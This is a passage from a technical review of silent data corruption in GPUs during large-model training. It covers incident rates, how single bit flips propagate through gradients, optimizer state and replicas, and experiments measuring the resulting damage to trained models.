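These rates are surprisingly close given how differently the companies collected them, but some of the agreement is luck. With only six events, the true Llama 3 rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 1.6 million to one per 9.7 million GPU-hours. The range for Lei and colleagues' 18 incidents is one per 1.2 million to one per 3.3 million, and even that assumes the incidents were independent, although some GPUs caused more than one.

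ByteDance's monitor found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the removal of faulty GPUs. That is plausible, but if the underlying rate had stayed constant, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. If new defects keep appearing after a year of use, as Zheng and colleagues found, removing the bad GPUs once will not keep the rate low.

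If all the monitored hours had come from a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs, it would have run for nearly five months. The 13 faulty GPUs would then be 1.3 per thousand, compared with Meta's figure of one per thousand devices, and about 3.6 times Alibaba's rate for processors. However, Lei and colleagues don't give the total number of GPUs, and a larger pool would lower the share.

Zheng and colleagues' system had found 40 defective GPUs by the time they submitted their paper. They don't report GPU-hours, so this total can't be converted into a rate. They also cite 6,096 "implicit errors" that ByteDance recorded in three months. That is almost 70 a day, so the category must include much more than silent corruption.

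#### Why the true rates are probably higher

The Llama 3 count includes only corruption that interrupted the job. At ByteDance, five out of six incidents caused no visible failure. If the same proportion applied to Llama 3, six interruptions would imply about 36 incidents, or one per 590,000 GPU-hours. That is probably an overestimate, because ByteDance's monitor led engineers to remove faulty GPUs that might have caused a visible failure later. But the real number could easily be several times six. The only reason it might be lower is that Meta only suspected silent corruption in these cases and may have been wrong about some.

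Lei and colleagues confirmed each incident before counting it, so 18 is a minimum for the jobs they monitored. To save time, their monitor checked only a sample of some calculations. It also skipped operations outside the model's main layers. They found another faulty GPU after its errors in those operations disrupted training. A different GPU triggered six warnings in a month, but offline tests could not reproduce a fault, so it is not among the 13 GPUs counted.

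The GPUs had also passed strict stress tests before ByteDance used them for training, so the incident rate excludes the most obviously defective devices. An operator with weaker tests should expect more incidents per GPU-hour.

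## How does one wrong value reach the model's weights?

Each training step replaces the activations and gradients, so a wrong number does lasting harm only if it changes the weights or the optimizer state. The size of that change depends on which bits are wrong and where in the step the error occurs.

### Which bit flips

Take a weight of 0.02 as an illustration. In FP32 it equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its exponent field holds 121, or 01111001 in binary. A single flipped bit has these effects:

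| Bit that flips | Result in FP32 | Result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | Changes by 0.000000002 | Changes by 0.00012 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Top exponent bit | 7 × 10³⁶ | 7 × 10³⁶ |
| Sign | −0.02 | −0.02 |

BF16 has the same eight-bit exponent field as FP32, so exponent flips do the same damage in both formats. But BF16 has 16 bits in total instead of 32, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the exponent. Flipping the lowest fraction bit also does more damage in BF16, because it changes the weight by 0.6 per cent instead of about a ten-millionth.

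Xia and colleagues give a rule for how flipping an exponent bit changes a value. If the bits are numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor, provided the result is finite. For bits 0 to 7, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then roughly 4 × 10⁹, 2 × 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10³⁸.

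This makes small numbers more vulnerable, because more of their exponent bits are 0. A gradient of 0.000001 has the exponent field 01101011. Flipping bit 4 multiplies it by 65,536, giving 0.066, while the same flip divides a weight of 0.02 by 65,536 and leaves it near zero. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divide the gradients by 2¹⁵ before clipping. This leaves the update unchanged but raises the exponent fields by 15 in between, so a flip of bit 4 would shrink this gradient instead of enlarging it. The top exponent bit is still 0 for any number below 2, so the method doesn't prevent the worst case, a flip of that bit.

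An experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues fits the rule well. They trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps and flipped one chosen bit in the BF16 inputs of matrix multiplications in about one step in ten. Flips in the fraction, the sign and the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the loss. Flips that changed a value by a factor of 256 or 65,536 raised the loss, and flips in the three highest exponent bits produced NaN.

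### From a wrong activation to a wrong gradient

A layer multiplies its inputs x by a matrix of weights W to get its outputs. In the backward pass it receives δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to each output, and computes

gradient of weight Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ xⱼ

gradient of input xⱼ = W₁ⱼδ₁ + W₂ⱼδ₂ + …

The weight gradients go to the optimizer after the backward pass, and the input gradients go to the layer before.

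Suppose a flipped bit changes one activation from 0.1 to 1.6. If the layer that takes it as input has 4,096 outputs, they all shift, and an output whose weight on that activation is 0.02 shifts by 0.03. Later layers compute the loss from the shifted outputs, so the δ that comes back in backpropagation is slightly wrong too. The wrong activation is also the xⱼ in the gradients of 4,096 weights, so that token's contribution to each of those gradients is about 16 times too large.

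An error in δ can spread further than an error in a finished weight gradient, which affects only that weight until clipping. One wrong δᵢ corrupts the gradient of every weight that feeds output i, and the sum in the second formula carries the error into the gradients of all earlier layers.

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) injected error patterns from a simulated GPU into thousands of small training runs. Faults in weight gradients did little harm to the finished model, while faults in layer outputs and input gradients did much more. *LLM-PRISM* attributes the difference to momentum, which smooths a bad weight gradient over several steps, and to averaging across GPUs. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because weight gradients computed from a wrong layer output go through the same averaging and momentum. The number of weights an error reaches probably matters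 more.

Altenbernd and colleagues, by contrast, found the forward pass fairly robust. The gradient norm was normally about 2, and it jumped to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity, only when they corrupted the backward pass. They flipped one bit in the inputs of individual instructions, whereas Tyagi and colleagues corrupted patches of whole tensors.

### How errors fade

The simplest way for an error to disappear is for the wrong value to be multiplied by zero. An activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero has the same effect when the wrong value is negative. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023), a University of Chicago dissertation, describes both cases. It simulated more than 2.9 million faults in training hardware, mostly with image-recognition models, and was the first large study of its kind.

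Programs that keep weights in FP32 usually convert them to BF16 for matrix multiplication. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.00012 apart, so rounding almost always removes an error of 0.000000002 from the BF16 copy. But the error remains in the FP32 copy, and in rare cases it changes which BF16 value the weight rounds to.

Normalisation limits large errors. Most language models regularly divide each token's activations by their root mean square, the square root of the average squared value. If one of 4,096 activations of size 1 becomes 10, the division makes the others only about 1 per cent smaller. If it becomes a million, the division reduces it to 64, the square root of 4,096, and no finite error can come out larger. But the other 4,095 activations shrink to almost nothing, so the layer loses most of its information about that token.

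The wrong value can also return in later layers because language models add each block's output to a running total that bypasses the normalisation. An error in that total stays there, and every later layer normalises it again.

Errors affect attention differently. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys to give each earlier token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give proportions of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If a fault changes the last score to 3,000, the third token's proportion rises to 100 per cent and the others fall to 0. The output still looks normal because its size is ordinary, but it comes from the wrong token.

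This may explain an odd result from Xia and colleagues. Faults in queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused large spikes that faded. The corrupted activations no longer exist after the step, so the lasting damage must have come through the gradients.

### From one accelerator to all of them

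Large runs train several copies of the model, called replicas, on different text, and the all-reduce gives every replica the same total gradient. An error in one replica's gradient therefore reaches all of them in the same form, as Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023) of the AI company Adept explain in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*. The replicas stay identical even though their weights are wrong, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

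Averaging weakens the error but often not by enough. Suppose 1,000 replicas each have a gradient of 0.000001 for some weight. If a flipped bit makes one of them 16 times too large, the average changes by a negligible 1.5 per cent. If the flip makes it 65,536 times too large, the average ends up about 65 times too large.

A NaN doesn't average out, because any sum that contains it is NaN. If one accelerator's gradient contains a NaN, the summed gradient contains one on every replica. The gradient norm then becomes NaN, and clipping usually multiplies every gradient by a factor computed from that norm. Unless the program skips the update, a single NaN can destroy every weight in one step, though engineers will notice quickly.

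### Clipping and Adam

Clipping to a norm of 1 multiplies every gradient by 1/‖g‖ when the norm ‖g‖ exceeds 1. Adam then changes each weight by about η · m / √v, where m and v are running averages that keep fractions β₁ and β₂ of their old values at each step.

Suppose a model has a billion weights, each with a gradient of about 0.00001. The gradient norm is about 0.3, so clipping to a norm of 1 changes nothing, and v, the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, is normally about 10⁻¹⁰. If the all-reduce then returns a million for one gradient, the norm is also about a million, so clipping divides every gradient by a million. The bad gradient becomes almost exactly 1, and all the others fall to about 10⁻¹¹.

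This step's gradients therefore contribute nothing to the other weights' updates. Those weights still move in the direction of earlier gradients, because m retains 90 per cent of its old value at β₁ = 0.9. Altenbernd and colleagues call this a momentum-only update and point out that one faulty accelerator can waste the work that thousands of healthy ones did in that step.

For the bad weight, m becomes 0.1. With β₂ = 0.999, v becomes 0.001, so the update is

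η × 0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.2η

Adam limits the move because the bad gradient enters both averages, and the large v in the denominator offsets the large m. A gradient of a billion would therefore move the weight no further than a gradient of a million. But momentum keeps pushing the weight the same way for a while, and the moves add up to about 32η. With a learning rate η of 0.0001, that is 0.0032, or 16 per cent of a weight of 0.02. With β₂ = 0.95, the value that Xia and colleagues use, the first move is only 0.45η and the total about 6η.

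The inflated v lasts much longer. It shrinks by a factor of β₂ per step, so the number of steps it needs to fall back to 10⁻¹⁰ is

ln(0.05 / 10⁻¹⁰) / −ln(0.95) ≈ 390 at β₂ = 0.95

ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹⁰) / −ln(0.999) ≈ 16,000 at β₂ = 0.999

In the meantime, ordinary gradients barely move the weight. Right after the error, with β₂ = 0.999, they move it about 3,000 times less than usual.

One frozen weight in a billion hardly matters, but a hardware fault can corrupt a whole block of gradients. If a million gradients are equally large, clipping reduces each to 0.001. The corresponding weights still move by about 3η each in the first step, and the excess in v takes about 2,300 steps to fall to the normal level.

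Engineers can instead cap each gradient element separately, so that limiting one corrupted value doesn't shrink the healthy gradients. An Amazon study, *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, tested this on hardware with real silent corruption. A suitable cap reduced the performance loss but could not prevent NaN values, and it sometimes made training worse on healthy hardware.

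Clipping can fail when the gradient norm overflows. If the program computes the norm in FP32, a single gradient value above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ causes this, because its square exceeds the largest FP32 number. The norm becomes infinite and 1/‖g‖ becomes zero, so clipping sets every finite gradient value to zero. This is fairly mild, since the run loses one step and v isn't inflated. If a gradient value is itself infinite, multiplying it by zero gives NaN.

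Without clipping, a large gradient can make v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, infinite. The update to that weight is then zero, and it stays zero because multiplying v by its decay factor of 0.999 leaves it infinite. Altenbernd and colleagues saw training stall completely in one such run. With clipping, the same faults caused repeated loss spikes, but training continued.

Experiments by He identified the same process in 2023. In some runs, training accuracy fell for 10 to 100 steps after a single fault and then stayed low. This happened only with optimizers such as Adam that divide by a history of past gradients, and only after values in that history had reached the billions or higher. The dissertation estimates that recovery could take millions of steps with a decay factor of 0.9999. Clipping to norm 1 would make this much less likely, because neither the clipped gradients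 nor the averages built from them can exceed 1. However, He notes that a fault can also change the averages directly, after clipping.

### Wrong weights and optimizer state

Adam limits the update from a bad gradient only because that gradient enters both m and v. If a fault changes m alone, v does not grow to compensate. In the example, m and √v are both about 0.00001, so a normal update is about equal to the learning rate. A bit flip that multiplies m by 65,536 makes the update about 65,536 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001, that changes the weight by about 6.6, when the weight should be about 0.02.

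Nothing limits an error in a stored weight either, since the optimizer only adds to or subtracts from the current value. If a flip turns 0.02 into 0.32, the weight is immediately wrong by 0.3, almost 100 times the total shift that the huge gradient caused. If Adam moved the weight back by one learning rate of 0.0001 per step, the correction would take 3,000 steps. The gradients might not push it back at all, because the other weights also adjust to the wrong value.

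Flips that greatly enlarge a weight are easier to notice. A weight of 7 × 10³⁶ would probably cause NaN or a huge loss in the next forward pass. Adam could never repair it, because FP32 numbers of that size are so far apart that subtracting 0.0001 leaves the value unchanged.

Errors that corrupt the weights directly should be rarer than bad gradients. ECC protects the weights and optimizer state in memory, so the main danger is the arithmetic of the update. He's dissertation concludes that, with an optimizer like Adam, a logic fault can create huge weights only during the update, which takes a tiny part of each step. However, programs usually do the update in FP32, the format in which three of ByteDance's four defective GPUs failed.

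### When replicas drift apart

If a machine makes an error while updating its weights, its copy differs from all the others. All-reduces don't correct this, because they give every replica the same total gradient, which each replica applies to its own weights. Weight decay, the small term that shrinks all weights, reduces the gap only slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, halving the gap takes about 69,000 steps. Meanwhile, the faulty copy computes its gradients from the wrong weights, and these are added to the total that every replica uses.

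The all-reduce can itself cause drift. In the common ring version, each machine splits its gradient into chunks and passes them around a ring. Each machine adds its own numbers to the chunks as they pass, until it has the finished total for one chunk. The machines then copy the finished chunks around the ring. An error in the additions gives every machine the same wrong total, but an error in the copying reaches only the machines further along the ring.

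Elsen and colleagues found this pattern at Adept. They compared checksums of the weights and optimizer state across machines and expected at most one machine to differ, but a third had one value and two thirds had another. Independent errors would almost never match like that, but a corrupted copy in the ring would explain it. Such errors are probably rare, as the monitoring at ByteDance suggested.

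*Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* shows that errors in the all-reduce can accumulate until training slows or fails to converge. It proposes synchronising the weights across replicas periodically, and more often when they have drifted further apart. Drift doesn't prove a hardware fault, since the comparisons between replicas described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* also exposed software bugs, including faulty communication code.

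In some training setups, engineers save memory by dividing the weights and optimizer state among the machines, so each number is stored on only one machine and there is no drift between copies to detect. Elsen and colleagues point out that if an update is wrong, there is no correct copy to compare it with, and every machine uses the wrong weight in the next step.

Replicas can stay identical to one another and still drift from the model that healthy hardware would have produced. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on faulty and healthy servers and found that the weights gradually diverged. The gap grew at similar rates on most faulty servers, although some made far more errors than others. The researchers suggest that the errors only start the divergence and training then amplifies it, because a small difference in the weights changes every later gradient.

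### Checkpoints that preserve the error

A checkpoint stores w, m and v, so restarting from one saved after the fault does not repair a wrong weight or an inflated average, even on healthy hardware. If a program saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and engineers notice an error 5,500 steps after it occurs, the five or six checkpoints saved since then are suspect. He's dissertation warns that every available checkpoint may be corrupted by the time engineers notice, because some faults take thousands of steps or more to show. Elsen and colleagues recommend restarting from a checkpoint old enough to be sure it predates the problem, which means repeating all the training since that checkpoint.

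When replicas have drifted apart, the effect of a restart depends on which one wrote the checkpoint. In the system that the Laguna report describes, the machines of a single replica write it together. If that replica is faulty, every replica restarts from its wrong weights. If a different replica is faulty, the restart removes the difference, although the faulty replica's earlier gradients have already affected the others.

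## How much have faulty chips changed trained models in experiments?

An operator can calculate how one wrong value changes the weights, but not how much worse a model becomes after a defective chip has worked on it for thousands of steps. Researchers have measured this either by training on faulty hardware or by deliberately corrupting numbers while training on healthy hardware.

### Fifteen faulty servers

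Ma and colleagues used 15 servers that had failed their cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both at once. Their compiler, XLA, fixes the order of every instruction, so all the healthy servers produced bit-identical results, and any difference within a pair had to come from the defect.

To see how often single calculations went wrong, the researchers compared the faulty server's output with the healthy server's after every attention block and every feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). After each comparison, they replaced the faulty server's numbers with the healthy server's so that one error could not cause the next. The test used a model with 16 layers, half as many as the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, and ran for 4,500 steps.

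They measured the gradient in a separate test on the full 32-layer model. Both servers computed a whole step, and the researchers compared the faulty gradient g′ with the healthy gradient g before copying the healthy weights across for the next step. The measure was

noise = ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

and they report the worst value for each server over 2,500 steps. The servers differed enormously:

| Server | Wrong numbers in the worst-hit type of block | Largest average error, as a multiple of the correct value | Worst gradient noise |
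|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 7,680 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1,120 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 in 6,400 | 7,392 | 3.7% |
| 9 | 1 in 91,000 | 9.6 × 10¹² | 1.7% |
| 14 | 1 in 330 million | 3.8 | 3.7% |
| 15 | 1 in 140 trillion | 0.02 | 0.04% |
| 2 | None | None | 0.2% |

On server 11, 2.9 per cent of the attention output values in the forward pass were wrong. Servers 2, 3 and 12 made no errors in the block test. The errors came in bursts. Servers 7 and 14 calculated correctly most of the time but had short spikes of errors. Servers 10 and 11 had their highest error rates in the first few steps, probably because starting a run loads the whole system more heavily.

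The error sizes are relative to the correct values. A wrong 0.1 in place of a correct 0.0000001 counts as an error of a million times, although 0.1 may be an ordinary value among its neighbours. This may partly explain why server 9, with errors trillions of times larger than the correct numbers, never shifted the whole gradient by more than 1.7 per cent.

Finally, the researchers let each pair train the 32-layer model for 2,500 steps without correcting anything. The loss curve on every faulty server matched the healthy one, even on server 10, where the block and gradient tests had found errors throughout. But the weights drifted apart. Server 13's weights stayed bit-identical to its partner's for 450 steps, then drifted quickly.

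Changed weights are not necessarily worse, since a new random seed also changes nearly all of them. But the matching loss is only weak evidence that the faults did no harm, because the runs were so short. Out of a 100,000-step schedule, they covered only the 2,000-step warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, and the 500 steps after it. Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes in these runs, but they did see some when the same servers fine-tuned an existing model. They suggest that 2,500 steps may be too few, or a model with 8 billion weights too small, for spikes to appear in pre-training.

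### When training settings make the damage worse

Three of the same researchers went on to ask which training runs are most vulnerable, in the Amazon study of gradient caps mentioned earlier. They used 12 faulty servers and a smaller model, with 24 layers and 2,304 activations per token, and trained it for 5,000 steps. They counted a faulty server as clearly worse if its final loss was more than 0.5 per cent above the healthy one. The learning rate and Adam's decay factor β₂ made a large difference:

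| Learning rate | β₂ | Healthy loss | Worst faulty loss | Clearly worse servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.6745 | 2.6790 (+0.17%) | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.6350 | 2.6434 (+0.32%) | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.6133 | Diverged on one server | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.7042 | 2.7114 (+0.27%) | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.7578 | 2.8428 (+3.08%) | 6 |

Percentage increases in loss understate the harm, because the loss is a logarithm. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Here, a 3.08 per cent higher loss means about 9 per cent more perplexity. A 0.17 per cent higher loss means less than half a per cent more perplexity, which could easily be luck, because it is the worst of 12 results and some faulty servers did slightly better than the healthy one with these settings.

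The most vulnerable learning rate also gave the healthy server its lowest loss, so an engineer who tunes for speed on healthy machines may choose the setting in which a faulty one does the most harm. The researchers attribute the pattern to general instability, since training on healthy hardware also had more loss spikes at high learning rates and high β₂. A higher β₂ may also contribute by keeping a huge gradient in Adam's running average for longer.

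The researchers conclude that corruption does more damage during warm-up. The server that diverged did so after a loss spike at around step 2,000, soon after warm-up ended at step 1,750. When they started from a checkpoint that a healthy server had saved at step 2,000, with the same learning rate and β₂, the worst faulty server finished only 0.05 per cent behind the healthy one. But in another set of runs, which started from a healthy checkpoint at step 3,000 with a learning rate of 0.002 and a β₂ of 0.99, five faulty servers finished clearly worse, by up to 1.21 per cent, even though the healthy server had no large spikes in that stretch.

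The researchers also trained two wider models with stable settings. On nearly every server, the final loss stayed within 0.13 per cent of the loss on the healthy server. The exception was a server that had shown no errors with the original model. It trained the model with 4,096 activations per token almost normally, but with 6,144 the gradients began to spike, the loss rose slowly and the run hit NaN. When the researchers skipped every step that contained a NaN, training still diverged after 1,500 steps. Large but finite gradients were still reaching the weights.

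Another server made errors with 2,048 activations per token and none with 1,024. A small model may not use the faulty circuit, or may not load the chip heavily enough to trigger errors. Results from small models could therefore understate how often errors occur, and also how much harm they do, because the same errors may affect a larger model more.

#### Capping each gradient entry

The gradient caps were an attempt to limit this damage. A fixed cap cuts any entry above a set size. An adaptive cap compares the square of each entry with Adam's running average for that weight and cuts it only if the ratio exceeds a threshold, so a threshold of 100 allows about ten times the usual size. At the learning rate of 0.005 the results were as follows:

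| Cap | Healthy loss | Worst faulty loss | Clearly worse servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6133 | Diverged | 5 |
| Fixed, 0.0002 | 2.6711 | 2.6691 | 0 |
| Fixed, 0.001 | 2.6154 | Diverged | 4 |
| Fixed, 0.005 | 2.6551 | Diverged | 1 |
| Adaptive, 100 | 2.6293 | 2.6511 | 1 |
| Adaptive, 1,000 | 2.6047 | 2.6331 | 5 |
| Adaptive, 10,000 | 2.6178 | 2.6570 | 3 |

The tightest fixed cap removed the gap between healthy and faulty servers, but only by worsening the results on all of them. With that cap, the healthy server's loss was 2.2 per cent higher than with no cap, and higher than the worst faulty server's loss under any of the adaptive caps. The adaptive caps prevented divergence with little or no increase in the healthy server's loss.

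Some of these differences are probably chance. A loose fixed cap should behave much like no cap, yet the loss on healthy servers was 0.04 higher with a cap of 0.005 than without one. That difference is larger than the gap between healthy and faulty servers in any of the adaptive rows. Neither fixed nor adaptive caps prevented the NaNs in the widest model.

### Injecting a simulated GPU's errors

Faulty servers are scarce, and their owners can't control when errors occur. Fault injection lets researchers control the timing and repeat an experiment thousands of times, but the results are only as realistic as the injected errors.

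Tyagi and colleagues, from the University of Rochester, NVIDIA and Duke University, simulated stuck connections in the circuits of an H100, with the number in each part of the chip proportional to its area. They discarded the faults that the hardware would have corrected or reported, and recorded which bits and which neighbouring numbers the rest corrupted. They then replayed more than 6,000 of these error patterns during 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which behaved as if it had a single permanent defect. The defect had a fixed probability of acting at each step, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent across runs.

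They classed a run as unchanged if its final perplexity was within 1 per cent of the healthy 28.54, because repeated healthy runs varied by that much. Between 57 and 76 per cent of runs were unchanged, depending on the model and number format. For the smaller model, the outcomes were approximately:

| Format | Unchanged | Perplexity changed by over 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
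| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (an 8-bit format) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by BF16 and FP16, because the FP8 runs that survived stayed closest to the healthy perplexity. The order reverses if the formats are ranked by the share of runs that finished unharmed. Which ranking matters depends on whether the operator is more worried about runs that crash or runs that finish with a damaged model. A crash wastes time, but engineers can see that something is wrong, whereas an FP16 run could finish with a perplexity up to about 600 per cent above normal. The maximum increase was about 400 per cent in BF16 and under 1 per cent in FP8.

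They attribute the pattern to the narrower range of lower-precision formats, which makes errors overflow to NaN more easily. That is true of FP8, but BF16 has a much wider range than FP16. For BF16, a better explanation seems to be how much one flipped exponent bit can change a number. Flipping a bit in FP16's five-bit exponent can multiply a number by at most 65,536 without overflowing. In BF16 the factor can reach 3 × 10³⁸, and a number that large will usually become infinity or NaN within a few operations. The FP16 error is more likely to stay finite and be trained into the model.

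Defects that corrupted 1 per cent of steps or fewer left perplexity indistinguishable from that of a healthy run in all three formats, and damage appeared from 5 per cent upwards. Even then, most runs survived. In FP16, with a defect that acted at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost exactly normal. But the worst 5 per cent of those runs ended at 192 or above, so the median is a poor guide to the risk to any one run. Defects that began at step 2,571 did more harm than those that began at step 5,142 or 7,713, which fits the Amazon finding about warm-up.

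Some damaged runs had loss spikes and recovered. Others had so many NaNs that the program skipped most of its updates and the loss climbed. A third group never produced a NaN but settled at a higher loss. In a fourth group, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy run, much as they did on the real faulty servers.

In all three formats, the location of the error in the training step predicted the outcome better than whether the program checked for NaN. Errors in layer outputs and input gradients did the most harm in these runs, crashing up to about 60 per cent of them at comparable fault rates.

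Tyagi and colleagues gave extra weight to patterns with a single flipped bit, which may make these errors less realistic. In the related simulation by Tung and colleagues, zeros were far more common than single-bit flips. A run in which whole blocks of numbers become zero may behave quite differently from one with a few enlarged values.

### Injecting errors into individual instructions

Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors into individual instructions as they ran on one real GPU. Their tool flipped a chosen bit in one input of a BF16 matrix-multiply instruction just before it ran, then restored the original value just afterwards. The hardware carried the error through the rest of the calculation as normal. Flips in the upper exponent bits did most of the harm. The researchers also tried all 32 lanes of a processor block (the positions in a group of threads that run together) and every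 fourth block on the chip, and the location made no noticeable difference.

How often the fault struck made a large difference. They trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps, repeated with ten random seeds, and flipped an exponent bit that can enlarge a number by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁹:

| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
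| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| All | 7.38 |

At one fault per 1,000 steps, the damage was indistinguishable from the variation between seeds. But a 1,000-step run has only one such fault on average, so this result doesn't show whether a hundred of them would add up over a longer run.

A longer experiment suggests that they do. The researchers trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps and injected a fault lasting one to five steps about every 100 steps. They targeted the two backward-pass calculations that had proved most sensitive, and bits that cause large errors but few NaNs.

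| Model size | Healthy loss | Loss with faults | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | About 12% |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | About 13% |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | About 8% |

The faulty runs ended at the level the healthy runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. With about 100 faults in each run, each fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps on average. Faults affected the larger models about as much as the small one, but the comparison stops early in training, before the largest model had overtaken the middle one even on healthy hardware.

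The optimizer settings may have made these losses worse. Altenbernd and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.999, a common default and the value at which the faulty Amazon servers did the most damage. Nobody has repeated their experiment at 0.95, so it is unclear how much of the lost progress comes from the faults themselves and how much from their effects lasting so long in the optimizer's state.

Xia and colleagues did use 0.95 and still found lasting damage, though with much denser faults. They trained models of about 1 billion and 0.6 billion weights on six GPUs and injected errors at nearly every step from step 1,222 to step 2,035. When each event corrupted ten numbers, the final loss rose by 0.017 in the larger model and 0.023 in the smaller, or about 2 per cent in perplexity. When each event corrupted 100,000 numbers, both runs diverged. The models were also barely trained, with perplexity still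 around 230, compared with 28.5 for the finished GPT-2 runs.

### Comparing real and injected errors

The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. Ten wrong numbers per event measurably harmed the models Xia and colleagues trained. On server 11, attention produced roughly half a million wrong numbers per layer for every 4,096-token sequence, but the loss curve didn't change.

The experiments' results probably differ mostly because the errors differed in size. Xia and colleagues flipped four different random bits in each number they corrupted. Eight of the 16 bits in a BF16 number belong to the exponent, which sets the number's scale, so about 96 per cent of their corrupted numbers had at least one exponent error. The defects that Tung and colleagues simulated flipped exponent bits least often. Ma and colleagues published only the worst error sizes for each server, not the typical ones, but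 if most of server 11's errors were in the last digits, ordinary rounding errors would be almost as large.

Injection studies can therefore exaggerate the harm of a typical error while showing quite accurately what a rare, large one does. They also miss how errors from real defects depend on the load on the chip and the numbers in the calculation, which change as the model trains. In all three studies, the researchers injected faults at random or on a schedule. The server that failed only with the widest model shows the difference, because an injected fault with a fixed probability would have affected all three models alike.

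None of the three groups corrupted the optimizer's FP32 update, either. Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted only BF16 matrix multiplications, and the other two groups corrupted only activations and gradients. Yet of the four ByteDance GPUs tested by number format, three failed in FP32 and none in BF16. These experiments have thus concentrated on the most common calculation in training, which may not be the one that defective GPUs most often get wrong.

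### When measurement changes the fault

The experiments with real servers have a different weakness, because checking a chip can stop it from failing. Server 14 made almost no errors in 4,500 steps of the block-by-block test, but in the gradient test its results differed from the healthy server's at every step. Ma and colleagues think the constant copying between servers in the block-by-block test kept the accelerators less busy, and that less busy chips fail less often.

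This is plausible, but the block test also used half as many layers as the gradient test and 16 sequences per batch instead of 256. Either change could alter the load on the chip. Whichever explanation is right, the "none" entries for servers 2, 3 and 12 mean only that they made no errors in the block test, since servers 2 and 12 had gradient noise of about 0.2 per cent in the gradient test. The published error frequencies are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a run at full speed.

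The choice of servers could bias the results in the other direction. All of them had failed a provider's tests, so they probably make errors more often than defective servers that pass. Synthetic tests missed most of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied at ByteDance, and some of those GPUs almost never made an error. A run on well-tested machines would mostly encounter faults that rarely cause errors. Each would do less harm per day than server 11 but could stay in the run for months.

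### From one server to ten thousand

The largest experiment described here used a model with 8 billion weights on one server, while Meta trained the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. In a run of that size, a faulty server supplies only a small part of each gradient. Suppose 1,000 servers contribute gradients of equal size and one of them has 5.1 per cent noise, the worst that Ma and colleagues measured. If all the gradients point the same way, the noise in the total is 0.005 per cent. Gradients from different text partly cancel, so the true figure would be higher, but even if they were completely unrelated it would be only about 0.16 per cent.

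However, dilution works only for errors of moderate size. Lei and colleagues describe a ByteDance run on about 10,000 GPUs in which silent corruption caused spikes in the loss and the gradient norm. The spikes disappeared after engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed training. One GPU among about 10,000 could therefore visibly disturb the whole model, an effect that could not have been predicted from an average over typical errors.

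The frequency of faults is another reason for caution in extrapolating. Google found corruption in about one step in 6,700 while training Gemini 2.5, well below the rates at which the short injection runs began to suffer. If every such step cost 35 steps of progress, as in the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, the run would lose

35 / 6,700 ≈ 0.5 per cent

of its progress. This is a very rough estimate. It assumes that a frontier model recovers from an error as quickly as one with 1.3 billion weights or fewer, and it uses faults that the researchers had picked for their severity. Google also repeated the suspicious steps, so it avoided much of this loss. But corruption that looked normal went uncounted, and the weight drift on the real servers suggests that it also changes the model.

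Directly measuring how much faulty chips changed a trained model would require a second run with the same data and settings but no hardware errors, and then comparing the two finished models. Ma and colleagues did this for 2,500 steps on one server. For a model that takes months to train on thousands of GPUs, a second run would roughly double the cost of training, and none of these studies attempted one.

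## Could silent corruption change evaluation results without notice?

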